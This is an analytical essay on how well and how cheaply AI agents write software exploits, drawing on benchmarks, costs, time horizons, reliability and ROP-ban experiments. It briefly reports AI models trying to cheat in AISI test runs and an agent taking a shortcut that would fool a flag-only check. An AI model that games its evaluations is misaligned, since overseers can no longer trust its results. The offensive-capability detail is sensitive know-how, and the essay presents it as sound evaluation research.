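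GPT-5.6 is the newest OpenAI model in any of the three benchmarks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in the spring, is the only Google model. The May scores therefore show what the best agents could do then, and they probably understate what today's best agents can do. It is harder to say by how much, because Mythos Preview already exploited about two-thirds of the ExploitGym bugs that at least one model had exploited, and nobody can tell how much room for improvement is left without knowing how many of the bugs that no model has exploited are exploitable.

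### What a success costs

A successful GPT-5.5 run on ExploitGym cost $22.99 on average. That figure leaves out the runs that failed, which someone also had to pay for. A fairer measure divides the total spending by the number of successes:

cost per success = (average cost of a run × number of runs) ÷ number of successes.

For GPT-5.5 this gives $34.55 × 898 ÷ 120, or about $259, which is eleven times as much. The same calculation for the other ExploitGym models whose costs Wang and colleagues report gives:

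| Model | Average successful run | Average of all runs | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $8.56 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | $3.75 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

Ranking the models by the cost of their successful runs gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by cost per success, which includes the money spent on failed runs. Weaker models succeed only on easy bugs, which they finish quickly, so their successful runs are cheap, but their failed runs on other bugs raise the cost of each success. Stronger models therefore produce working exploits for less money.

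On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview cost an average of $203.93 a run. It had three runs at each of 41 bugs and exploited 18 of them, which comes to about $1,390 per bug exploited. An attacker would pay somewhat less by stopping after the first success on a bug. These are hard targets with their defences on. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of these bugs against the version of V8 in use.

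In CyberBinGym, each success cost about $141 for GPT-5.6 and $248 for Claude Opus 5, while Kimi K3's runs cost about $3,800 in total without producing an exploit. The price of an exploit hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, although GPT-5.6 was working without source code or a trigger. GPT-5.5's successes in ExploitGym cost $259 each, but CyberBinGym accepts exploits that use any bug, and by that standard GPT-5.5's 210 flags would have cost $148 each.

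Repeated attempts raise the success rate, but each adds less than the one before. Wijayadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 three times on 20 of their tasks. They estimate that it exploits 11.7% of them with one attempt, 20% with two and 25% with three. Someone who retried only the failed tasks would need about nine runs per success in the first round, eleven in the second and sixteen in the third.

What an attacker pays depends on how much choice they have. An attacker who will take any working exploit can spread the cost of failures over many bugs and pay something like $259 for each. If they can tell beforehand which bugs an agent will manage, the price falls towards $23. And if they need one particular bug, they may pay for run after run and get nothing. Carlini and colleagues make a similar point about finding bugs. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known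 for its security, cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed. (Those runs also found several dozen other bugs.)

### What the agent gets that an attacker may lack

An agent given a trigger knows which input reaches the bug, and so roughly where the bug is. An attacker working on an N-day may have only the fix. Lacking a trigger seems to matter less than it used to, since the best agents in ExploitBench and CyberBinGym started without one and made their own for about nine bugs in ten. It would matter more for weaker models. Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, triggered only five of ExploitBench's 41 bugs. An attacker who wants a zero-day also has to find the bug.

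With source code, an agent can read how the program works and build its own copies to experiment on. Attackers have the source code for Linux and most of Chrome, but not for Windows or most of the software inside phones and routers. ExploitGym has no Windows, iOS or Android targets. GPT-5.6's 20 exploits in CyberBinGym show that an agent can sometimes succeed without source code, but not how much difference it makes, because no model has attempted the same bugs with and without it. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program, and that they have used this to find and exploit vulnerabilities in closed-source browsers and operating systems. As of April, they had published none of these vulnerabilities because none had been fixed.

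Having the fix helps agents a lot. On 20 CyberBinGym tasks, GPT-5.6 triggered 18 bugs and exploited five when it had both the vulnerable and the fixed program, but triggered only 11 and exploited two when it had the vulnerable one alone. Comparing the two versions can point the agent to the bug, and running an input on both confirms that it has found the right one. A written description of the bug did not help in the same way. On 50 tasks, GPT-5.6 did slightly worse with a description than without one. Attackers get the fix whenever a vendor publishes an update, so CyberBinGym is realistic in this respect for N-days.

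ExploitGym also provides the exact compiled program the target runs and its startup settings. Exploits often depend on such details. Carlini and colleagues expect that recompiling the Linux kernel with different settings would break the specifics of their published exploits. An attacker who downloads a popular program in its standard form may have a copy identical to the target's, but a company's server could be running any of several versions, and the attacker may have to guess which.

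The agent can also crash the ExploitGym target any number of times and request a clean one. An attacker developing an exploit on their own copy of the program can do the same, so the resets are realistic at that stage. But the benchmark also lets the final attack fail repeatedly without consequence, and some of the exploits that worked with mitigations on depended on repeated guessing. Against a real server, each wrong guess might crash the service and alert someone.

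In other ways, the benchmarks are harder than a real attack would be. ExploitGym allowed one attempt per bug, blocked web searches, and supplied no specialist tools for analysing vulnerabilities or writing exploits. An attacker can make repeated attempts, search the web, use specialist tools, and let the agent run for days. An attacker can also try several models, which helps because they succeed on different bugs. In ExploitGym's two-hour runs, GPT-5.5 exploited 26 bugs that no other tested model did.

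## How long experts and AI agents take

An agent's working time is easy to measure because the software that runs it keeps a log. Measuring an expert's time means finding and paying someone who can write exploits, then waiting, perhaps for weeks, to see whether they finish. So most claims that AI is faster compare a measured time for the agent with a rough estimate for the human, and the speed-up can look large or small depending on that estimate.

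### Where the human times come from

The best estimate of how long an expert takes comes from timing one on the same task the agent gets. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) timed experts on over a third of the hacking tasks in its main test suite, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* These timings are still rough, since another expert might have been faster or slower, and AISI has only a few timings for its longest tasks.

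Expert solving times are easier to get from hacking competitions. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams race to solve set puzzles, and the organisers record when the first team solves each one. Because this is the fastest team's time, it doesn't show how long a typical expert would need. It can also understate the work involved. If four teammates work on a puzzle together for two hours, they do eight hours of work, but the recorded time is two hours. The recorded time can also be too long, because the team may have finished other puzzles before starting that one.

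When nobody has timed a task, researchers ask experts to estimate how long it would take, as AISI does for the rest of its suite. AISI accepts that these estimates could be too high or too low. Resilient Cyber's *The AI cyber capability curve* reports that AISI also estimates an expert would need about 20 hours for "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

The estimate that writing an exploit takes "weeks" is the most common one in headlines, but it has the weakest support. It usually comes from general experience or from how long past attacks took to appear.

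### Time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in expert human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The method comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Researchers give a model many tasks, compare its success rate with the human time for each task, and fit a curve such as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes an expert time t, h is the horizon at 50% success, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at 80% success is shorter, h / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, a model with a three-hour horizon at 50% success has a 45-minute horizon at 80%. Horizons at different success rates therefore can't be compared directly.

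A time horizon is given in human time, which measures how hard a task is, not how fast the model completes it. A model with a three-hour horizon might take ten minutes or two days to finish a three-hour task.

In mid-2025, Peters applied METR's method to five sets of hacking tasks (*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*). The best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts six minutes, and this time horizon was doubling about every five months. The human times were uncertain, because the estimates relied heavily on AI assistance and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag contests (Peters, 2025, *Extending cyber task horizons*). When a reader objected that first-solve times are the fastest times, not typical ones, Peters agreed that this could help explain why the horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software engineering.

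Lyptus Research, a non-profit safety group, extended the work with ten professional security practitioners and 291 tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes its main result, which is that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours at 50% success and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 3.2 hours. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Clark describes the human times as estimates that the professionals "calibrated", so the times for the 291 tasks may not all have been measured directly.

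Going from six minutes to three hours is a thirtyfold rise, or about five doublings, in roughly eight months. At either study's rate, there should have been fewer than two doublings. The newest models were ahead of Lyptus's trend, which explains some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from changes in the tasks, the testing and the human times on which the horizons depend.

The horizon also depends on how many tokens the model may use. Lyptus's main results allowed two million per task. Raising the limit to ten million increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At Lyptus's recent doubling rate, an increase of that size would take about ten months of progress, but attackers who can pay for more tokens can get it immediately.

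AISI uses a stricter success rate of 80% and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the trend doesn't depend on any one model.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well past it. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. When a model hardly ever fails, a curve can't show the task length at which it starts to fail, so AISI's horizons for these two models have very wide error bars. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

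Later results from AISI don't extend the curve. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed about as well on 70 of its tasks as the best models released four months earlier. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. Five hours is impressively fast for breaking into a whole network, but that is a different job from writing an exploit for one memory-corruption bug.

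Most of the tasks behind the horizons also involve work other than writing memory-corruption exploits. Lyptus drew on seven benchmarks. Two of them, NL2Bash and CyBashBench, test whether a model can write correct shell commands. Three are collections of capture-the-flag puzzles, which mix exploitation with subjects like cryptography and web security. CVE-Bench covers web applications. Only CyberGym consists mainly of memory-corruption bugs in real software, and its tasks require triggering a bug, not exploiting it. AISI gives a single horizon for its whole suite, which covers vulnerability research and exploitation, reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. Both studies are good evidence that agents are getting better at hacking in general, but weak evidence about how long an agent or a person takes to write a memory-corruption exploit.

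The expert group that Ablon studied took a median of 22 days per exploit, or about 125 hours if its members kept normal working days, which is ten times as long as AISI's longest task. If Lyptus's trend continued from 3.1 hours, agents would reach a 125-hour horizon in the second half of 2028, yet Mythos Preview was already writing exploits for the Linux kernel in April 2026. An expert might have needed far less than 125 hours for those bugs, or agents might be better at exploits than at other hacking tasks of the same length. The second explanation wouldn't be surprising, since a program can check an exploit automatically. AISI also warns that models easily complete some tasks that humans find hard.

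### Eight hours on FreeBSD

In March 2026, three days after FreeBSD's developers published an advisory about a kernel bug, the security company Calif asked Claude for an exploit that would give an attacker full remote control of a machine. According to Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell*, work began at 9:45 in the morning and Claude had a working exploit by 5 in the afternoon. Calif rounds this up to eight hours and puts Claude's own working time at about four. The person working with Claude was away from the keyboard for much of the day.

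The human still did a fair amount. Calif published all 44 messages its researcher typed. Many were about the test machine or making the write-up clearer, but in others the researcher steered the work. He or she rejected approaches that a remote attacker couldn't have used, told Claude to go step by step, and at one point sent it to an earlier exploit that had solved a similar problem. Someone who didn't know what a remote exploit should look like would have struggled to write those messages.

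The target was also an easy one, because this version of FreeBSD did not randomise the kernel's addresses and no stack canary protected the buffer that overflowed. Claude still had to solve several problems specific to this kernel, so one reader was a little harsh in commenting that AI could now do the kind of exploit development that people did in the 1990s. But Calif says a modern Linux kernel would have been harder.

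The four hours measure the agent's working time, but Calif didn't time an expert on the same bug. An expert facing so few defences might have needed a day or a fortnight. The exercise is better evidence about how much human labour is needed, since it took one person's intermittent attention for one day. Mythos Preview soon exploited the same FreeBSD bug with no guidance.

### From a fix to an exploit

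The claim that AI has cut exploit writing from weeks to hours comes largely from an Anthropic study, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026). The study measured how quickly models could work back from a fix to an exploit, using 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 to the Windows kernel.

For Firefox, a model received the change to the source code and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. For Windows, which is closed-source, it worked from the compiled programs, Microsoft's short advisory, and the output of standard reverse-engineering tools, which had taken about two hours to prepare. Each model had three tries at each bug. A Windows exploit counted if it gave an ordinary user's account full control of a fresh machine. A Firefox exploit had to read a secret file that the engine normally can't reach, and fail on the fixed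 version.

Mythos Preview did far better than the other models:

| Target | Result | Bugs | First success | Last success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox engine | Trigger | 14 of 18 | about 12 minutes | about 3 hours |
| Firefox engine | Exploit | 8 of 18 | just under 1 hour | about 12 hours |
| Windows kernel | Trigger | 18 of 21 | 31 minutes | within 6 hours |
| Windows kernel | Exploit | 8 of 21 | not stated | 5.7 hours, according to Axios |

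Claude Opus 4.8 produced nearly as many triggers, 11 for Firefox and 15 for Windows, but only two Firefox exploits and no Windows ones.

Press reports often failed to distinguish triggers from exploits. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* states that Mythos Preview developed exploits for 18 of the Windows bugs, the first of them in 31 minutes. Those 18 were triggers, which cost about $2,200 in total, or $122 each. The model produced only eight exploits, which cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each.

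Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) distinguishes triggers from exploits and reports that the longest exploit took about 5.7 hours. Xiao and colleagues don't give that number in their text, where the nearest figure is six hours for the triggers. The 5.7-hour figure may still be right, but it is safer to say only that the Windows exploits took hours.

Anthropic also blurs the distinction between triggering a bug and exploiting it in one place. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows bugs as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Xiao and colleagues write that Mythos Preview produced triggers for 13 of the 14, and suggest that Microsoft's ratings may need to change. But a trigger doesn't contradict a prediction about exploitation. The one full exploit they mention for a bug rated "Exploitation Unlikely" is much better evidence that the ratings may need to change.

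The times in the table are best cases, because each is the fastest of three tries at a bug and the clock restarts for every bug. "Within six hours" therefore means that the slowest of the 18 triggers took less than six hours. Producing all 18 in that time would require running the agents in parallel. Xiao and colleagues write that a lone operator can turn a month's patches into working exploits "in a single afternoon", but that operator would need dozens of agents running at once and would still have no exploit for 13 of the 21 Windows bugs.

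An AI agent could also get a fast result by cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models tried to break the rules in 7.8% to 14.1% of AISI's test runs. Xiao and colleagues re-ran the Windows exploits on clean machines and had another model check for cheating, so their times are more trustworthy than most.

### Where "weeks" comes from

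Headlines compared AI with human experts, as in The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. Xiao and colleagues didn't time a human on any of the study's 39 bugs, and rely on past incidents for the human side of the comparison. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix in 2017. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a bug in widely used networking equipment, took about two weeks to appear in 2023. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

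These figures measure when an exploit appeared, not how long anyone worked on it. An expert who ignored a bug for 50 days and then exploited it in two would be recorded as taking 52 days. The 59 days for WannaCry are especially misleading because they include no time spent working back from Microsoft's fix. WannaCry relied on an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed before the fix existed, and that hackers later stole and published. Attackers were also exploiting Citrix Bleed before its fix came out, so the two weeks measure only how long it took somebody to publish an exploit.

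Ablon's data are a better basis for "weeks", because they record development time. But they are old and not confined to memory corruption. They also come from work on zero-days, and an expert who already has the fix should be faster. However, a modern Windows kernel has more defences than most of the group's targets did, which should slow the work. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

The comparison also counts the agent's failures differently from the expert's. Mythos Preview's times cover only the eight Windows bugs it exploited. If an expert took a week on each of those eight and also exploited five of the remaining 13, the agent would be much faster on the eight but would have failed on the other five. An average over successes alone would leave out those five failures.

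The study also compares exploit times with how long fixes take to reach users. The median wait between a fix appearing in Firefox's public source code and reaching users was 19 days, and Mozilla is quick by industry standards. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the machines in a fleet, and doesn't force a restart until day 11. An exploit that arrives within 12 hours is earlier than all of these, whether an expert would have needed two days or two months. For anyone who has to install updates, this matters more than how much faster AI is than an expert.

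### Experts and agents on the same bug

None of these studies reports how long an expert exploit developer and an agent each took on the same memory-corruption bug. AISI comes closest, since it has timed experts on some of the tasks it gives to agents. But its horizon results show whether the agents succeeded, not how quickly, and don't separate memory corruption from other tasks.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) did test both on the same target, but on a different task, finding ways into a live organisation's network. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, compared well with the professionals and cost much less. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, whereas a normal test of this kind lasts one or two weeks. This put any who work slowly but thoroughly at a disadvantage. The organisation's IT staff knew about the test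 and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The study also had too few participants for a meaningful statistical test.

Competition times are of limited use for comparing how long experts and AI agents take. At Pwn2Own, the best-known contest for exploiting browsers and phones, contestants write their exploits beforehand and have a few minutes on stage to show that they work, so the contest time leaves out weeks of preparation. Capture-the-flag contests do time the work itself, but they use puzzles designed to be solvable within a day or two.

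An expert's time could also vary greatly depending on whether they work without AI, use a chatbot or direct an agent. The difference between using a chatbot and directing an agent can be large. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that agents have made it possible to solve challenges that people using the chatbots of 2025 could not. Most claims that experts take "weeks" refer to experts working without AI, and fewer experts now work that way.

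Several tests support the "hours" in "weeks to hours", at least for the bugs that agents can exploit. The "weeks" could be roughly right, but nobody has checked it on the same bugs, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain. An agent that finished one of the Windows exploits in six hours was eight times as fast as an expert who would have needed two days, but 88 times as fast as one who would have needed 22 days. Choosing between those figures would require a trial that gives experts and agents the same bugs.

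The saving in expert labour is more certain than the saving in elapsed time. Once Xiao and colleagues had built their test system, Mythos Preview wrote its exploits without help, so it took almost none of an expert's time, whether the expert would have needed two days or 22 for each one.

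## Whether AI-written exploits are as good as an expert's

An exploit that takes an afternoon to write isn't much use if it crashes the target two times out of five. People who buy or use exploits professionally want to know how often one works, on which versions of the target, whether the target keeps running afterwards, and whether anyone is likely to notice. They also want to know how much of an attack it completes, such as whether it escapes a browser's sandbox.

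Google has set minimum success rates in its programmes that pay researchers for exploits. Under one set of rules for kernelCTF, which covers the Linux kernel, Google offered a base reward of $21,337 and another $10,000 if the exploit succeeded in at least 90% of runs. An exploit couldn't earn the bonus if somebody had to supply the kernel's location in memory. For a kernel with experimental defences that partly randomise memory allocation, Google accepted only exploits that worked at least 70% of the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Bug Bounty Program Expands to Chrome V8, Google Cloud* reports that the V8 programme, v8CTF, asked for "reasonably stable" exploits, meaning ones that succeeded at least 80% of the time and ran in under five minutes.

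The other criteria are harder to quantify. A failed kernel exploit can crash the whole machine, and a successful one can leave behind damaged memory that crashes it an hour later. Either crash might alert someone. Anthropic counts delivering an exploit and evading detection as separate steps from writing it, each requiring its own time and resources.

### What one captured flag shows

Many of the published results for AI agents are single successes. An agent passes an ExploitGym task by retrieving the flag once. In Calif's FreeBSD exercise, Claude wrote two different exploits, and Ryan A. (2026), in *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell (CVE-2026-4747)*, reports that both worked on the first try. That is impressive, but it says little about how often they would work. If an exploit succeeds in all n of its test runs, the lowest success rate consistent with that result,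 at 95% confidence, is

p_min = 0.05^(1/n).

If an exploit succeeds in a single test run, we can be 95% confident only that it works at least 5% of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it works at least 80% of the time takes 14 successes in a row, and showing 90% takes 29.

A captured flag reveals even less about the other criteria, because the target is one fixed build that nobody is watching.

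ExploitBench tests reliability a little better. It runs each submission three times with different memory layouts and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. If the runs are independent, an exploit that works 95% of the time would pass 86% of the time, and one that works 60% of the time would pass 22% of the time. But an agent can submit any number of times and keeps the credit once it passes, so with five submissions, the exploit that works 60% of the time would have about a 70% chance of passing at least once.

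Lee and Brumley argue that exploits that pass ExploitBench should be reliable in the environment tested. They make no claims about whether an exploit would still work when the attacker is unsure of the target's version, evade security software, or let the attacker stay on the machine afterwards. They warn against reading ExploitBench scores as the success rate of real attacks.

### An exploit that experts had ruled out

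The best evidence that AI can write high-quality exploits is one Mythos Preview wrote for CVE-2023-6702, a bug in V8. According to Cheng and colleagues, the publicly known exploits for this bug depended on chance, while Mythos Preview's did almost the same thing every time. Seunghyun Lee, ExploitBench's first author, had once discussed Mythos Preview's plan with the author of an earlier exploit for the bug, and they "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. Lee writes that Mythos Preview carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly", with no public information on the technique to draw on.

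This is stronger evidence of skill than a benchmark score, because someone who knew the problem well had considered the same solution and thought it impractical. It is less clear that the AI's exploit works more often than one written by a human.

Lee and Yun (2024), in *From the Vulnerability to the Victory*, describe their own exploit for the same bug, which was v8CTF's second valid entry. The exploit depended on a random value that they couldn't control, but they contained the damage from a failed try so that it could try again. Their abstract reports a success rate of nearly 100%. Repeated tries can reach such a rate even when each one is unlikely to work. If each had a one-in-three chance, for example, at least one of ten tries would succeed 98% of the time.

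A buyer who only counted successes might therefore see no difference between the two exploits, but might still prefer Mythos Preview's because an exploit that works without repeated failures should be faster and leave fewer crashes for someone to notice. Cheng and colleagues don't give the success rate of Mythos Preview's exploit.

David Brumley, who co-wrote ExploitBench, discusses two more cases in a post for Bugcrowd, a security company. Mythos Preview wrote the first x86-64 exploit for one V8 bug (x86-64 is the type of processor in most PCs). The people who reported the bug had not managed to write one. The model also exploited a bug that had no public exploit to copy. Brumley considers the model comparable to a well-trained specialist and better than most security researchers on such a target, but not yet equal to the very best human experts.

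Brumley worked on AEG and Mayhem, so he is well qualified to judge, but Bugcrowd sells training environments to AI companies. The post also carelessly credits GPT-5.5 with getting past V8's sandbox on about half the bugs, while the ExploitBench paper reports no more than two of the 41 in any set-up.

### When memory isn't in the state the agent expects

Fujiwara, Nishizaka and Sugiyama, in *Where Do LLM Agents Fail in Binary Exploitation?*, a poster from the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 on 28 exploitation puzzles from hacking competitions held after the models' training data ended. Each agent had up to three attempts at a puzzle, with an hour for each attempt. Two people with at least five years' experience of exploitation then read the logs of the failed runs to see how far each had got.

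| Stage reached | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Found the bug | 27 of 28 | 26 of 28 |
| Learned a memory address at run time | 15 | 18 |
| Solved the puzzle | 11 | 16 |

Both agents nearly always found the bug but often failed to find the memory addresses they needed in the running program. Sometimes they skipped that step. In one puzzle, GPT-5.3 gained the ability to redirect the program before it had a valid address to redirect it to. The program crashed, and the agent had to redesign the exploit and ran out of time.

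In another puzzle, Claude triggered the bug correctly but damaged the program's records of which memory was free in the process. The program did not crash at that point, but the damage made every later step fail. Claude kept retrying the same approach without working out why.

Fujiwara and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is hidden runtime state, not any particular type of bug. The same obstacle could make a finished exploit unreliable, because memory on a real target will differ from memory on the test machine. If the exploit works in testing but fails on the target, a developer who can't tell what has changed can't fix it.

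Some of these failures came from a lack of time. With two hours per attempt instead of one, Claude's total rose from 11 to 16 out of 28, and GPT-5.3's rose from 16 to 23. On eight of the hardest puzzles, giving the agents the logs of their own failed attempts raised their success rate per attempt from 2% to 26%. The researchers say that address randomisation remains an effective barrier even when agents get more time, which seems too strong given GPT-5.3's result with the extra hour. Both models are also older than Mythos Preview. The poster is therefore more useful for understanding how agents fail than for estimating how often today's agents fail.

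### Where people stepped in

In several of the most impressive cases, people worked alongside the agents. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes a system that the security company Quarkslab built and tried on FreeRDP, an open-source remote desktop program. The agents explored the code, proposed ways to attack it, and wrote triggers. A researcher checked each important step and decided which leads deserved more time. Together they found two vulnerabilities that an attacker can chain to run code on the user's machine.

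The FreeRDP work doesn't show that the agents needed this supervision, because Quarkslab never intended to run them unattended. Lair's reason for supervising them is that somebody would have to redo an unsupervised tool's work to check its conclusion. Plausible but false reports can waste a lot of time. For curl, the share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5% as AI-generated reports arrived. This argument for supervision is stronger for finding bugs than for exploiting them, because a program can check whether an exploit works.

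But an automatic check only helps if it tests the right thing. Praetorian, another security company, describes an agent that, while working on the FreeBSD kernel, tried to load a module containing the code fragments its exploit needed. Anyone who can load modules into a kernel already controls the machine, so an exploit that relied on this would be useless to an attacker. An expert would notice the problem at once, but the exploit might still pass a test that only looked for a captured flag.

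Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* gives the most detail on how people and AI models divided the work. Three people working part-time spent three months using Claude, Codex and Gemini to build an exploit that chained five Chrome vulnerabilities. They had the whole chain working on Windows in early May 2026, but it failed more often than they wanted. A couple more weeks of occasional tuning raised its success rate to about 100%. The AI models did most of this delicate work, which involved arranging memory so that the data the exploit needed was in the right place. The researchers set the required reliability and tested the exploit whenever a model reported that it had finished.

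The researchers also had to help Claude move the exploit from a standalone version of V8 into Chrome. None of its strategies worked until one of them gave it a four-word hint, and then it solved the problem immediately. ExploitBench uses a standalone version of V8 too, so some exploits that pass there might need similar help to work in a browser.

Adapting an exploit to a different target can also be easy for an agent. In *Feeding Claude Phrack Articles for Fun and Profit* (Ryan A. and Duong, 2026), Claude needed one prompt and 90 minutes to reproduce an exploit for rsync, a file-copying program, on a different type of processor. The new version took five minutes to run. When told this was slow, Claude made it 20 times faster.

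Agents can also write exploits without help, as Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's tests. In the Chrome and rsync cases, people helped partly by deciding what counted as a good enough exploit. Claude made the rsync exploit faster only after someone complained.

### From one excellent exploit to reliable ones

The CVE-2023-6702 exploit doesn't show that AI-written exploits are as reliable as an expert's, since people chose to write about it because it was remarkable. Lee and Brumley don't report success rates for the other bugs that Mythos Preview exploited, or for human exploits of the same bugs. The model also wasn't fully consistent at writing exploits. On the 18 bugs where it ran its own code in ExploitBench's main runs, it typically did so in two runs out of three. Experts are inconsistent too. Google offers a bonus for 90% reliability, which it would have little reason to do if every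 human exploit achieved it.

How much reliability matters depends on the attacker. Suppose that one exploit works 60% of the time and another 95%, that these rates hold on the real target as well as in testing, and that separate attempts are independent. An attacker has a single attempt, because a failure crashes the target and alerts its owner. If success is worth V to the attacker and failure costs L, the attempt is worthwhile when

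pV > (1 − p)L,

where p is the exploit's success rate. With the 60% exploit, success must be worth at least two-thirds of what failure would cost. With the 95% exploit, it need be worth only a nineteenth. Other attackers would see a smaller or larger difference:

| Situation | 60% exploit | 95% exploit |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at one target fails | 40% | 5% |
| Three exploits in a chain, each this reliable, all work | 22% | 86% |
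| Targets compromised out of 1,000, with one attempt at each | 600 | 950 |
| At least one success in four attempts at the same target | 97% | over 99.9% |

A spy agency with only one attempt would be eight times as likely to fail with the worse exploit. The difference would matter much less to a criminal attacking home routers, especially if the routers restarted after each crash, letting the criminal try again.

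An exploit that works 95% of the time and one that works 60% of the time would probably both capture a flag in a single test, so a benchmark could easily score them as equal. Ten runs would usually be enough to tell them apart, since the more reliable exploit has a 60% chance of succeeding every time and the other has less than a 1% chance. Attackers can run the same test on their own copy of the target, if it matches the real one closely enough, and tell the agent to keep tuning the exploit until it passes.

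## What happens when return-oriented programming is ruled out

Shacham described return-oriented programming (ROP) in 2007, and people have published exploits and tutorials that use it since then. Any large language model was trained on many of them. When an agent exploits a bug with ROP, it may have worked out the attack itself or reproduced one from its training data and filled in the addresses. The finished exploit looks the same either way. To find out which happened, researchers can block ROP and see whether the agent finds another technique.

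Tests unrelated to security use the same idea. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (2024) introduced "denial prompting", in which a model solves a programming problem, then has to solve it again after researchers ban a technique it used, such as recursion. Each round adds another ban. *CreativeBench* (2026) also requires that each ban leave the problem solvable and that someone be able to check whether the model obeyed it.

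Banning familiar ideas doesn't always lead to better ones. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) found that banning ideas a model had already used made its stories and poems more novel but lowered its novelty scores, which also count quality, on a set of practical problem-solving puzzles. Practical problems, including exploiting a bug, may have only a few good solutions, and some bugs may not be exploitable without ROP. An agent that succeeds under a ban has therefore found another way, but a failure could mean either that the agent lacked ingenuity or that no other exploit existed.

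Using a new bug also prevents an agent from remembering an exploit for that bug, though it can still remember the technique. Anthropic turned to new real-world tasks after Mythos Preview nearly reached the maximum score on its older benchmarks.

### Rules, mitigations and missing information

The simplest way to rule out ROP is to tell the agent not to use it. Someone then has to read each exploit to check that the agent complied, and decide whether similar techniques count as ROP. Real attackers don't have to follow such a rule, so the result is weak evidence about real targets.

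If the target has a shadow stack, an exploit that relies on return-oriented programming (ROP) fails, so nobody has to judge whether the exploit used ROP. This is also more realistic than banning ROP by rule, because real machines have shadow stacks. But researchers often turn on several mitigations together, and then nobody can tell which one affected the result.

Researchers can also withhold information, such as the source code or the memory layout at the start of the attack. This leaves every technique available but gives the agent more to work out. Blocking web searches stops the agent from looking up a published exploit, but it may still recall one from its training data.

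Lee and Brumley point out that switching off a defence such as V8's sandbox changes which ability a test measures. Switching on a defence also changes what is measured. The task is harder without ROP, so an agent that scores 60% with it and 20% without it hasn't necessarily lost two-thirds of its skill.

### QuickJS with a shadow stack

Heelan's January 2026 experiment tested whether agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 could exploit a zero-day bug in the QuickJS interpreter. Heelan's own Opus 4.5 agent had found the bug, so the models could not have memorised a published exploit. The agents faced six scenarios with different defences and goals. The goals included opening a command shell, writing a file and connecting back to an attacker's server. The constraints included a rule against writing fixed memory offsets into the exploit and a heap whose starting state the agent didn't know.

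The agents produced over 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Both read the source code, debugged, and used trial and error to turn the bug into the ability to read and change the program's memory. Most scenarios took them less than an hour. Heelan gave each agent ten runs, each capped at 30 million tokens. That many tokens cost about $30 with Opus 4.5, so ten full runs would have cost about $300.

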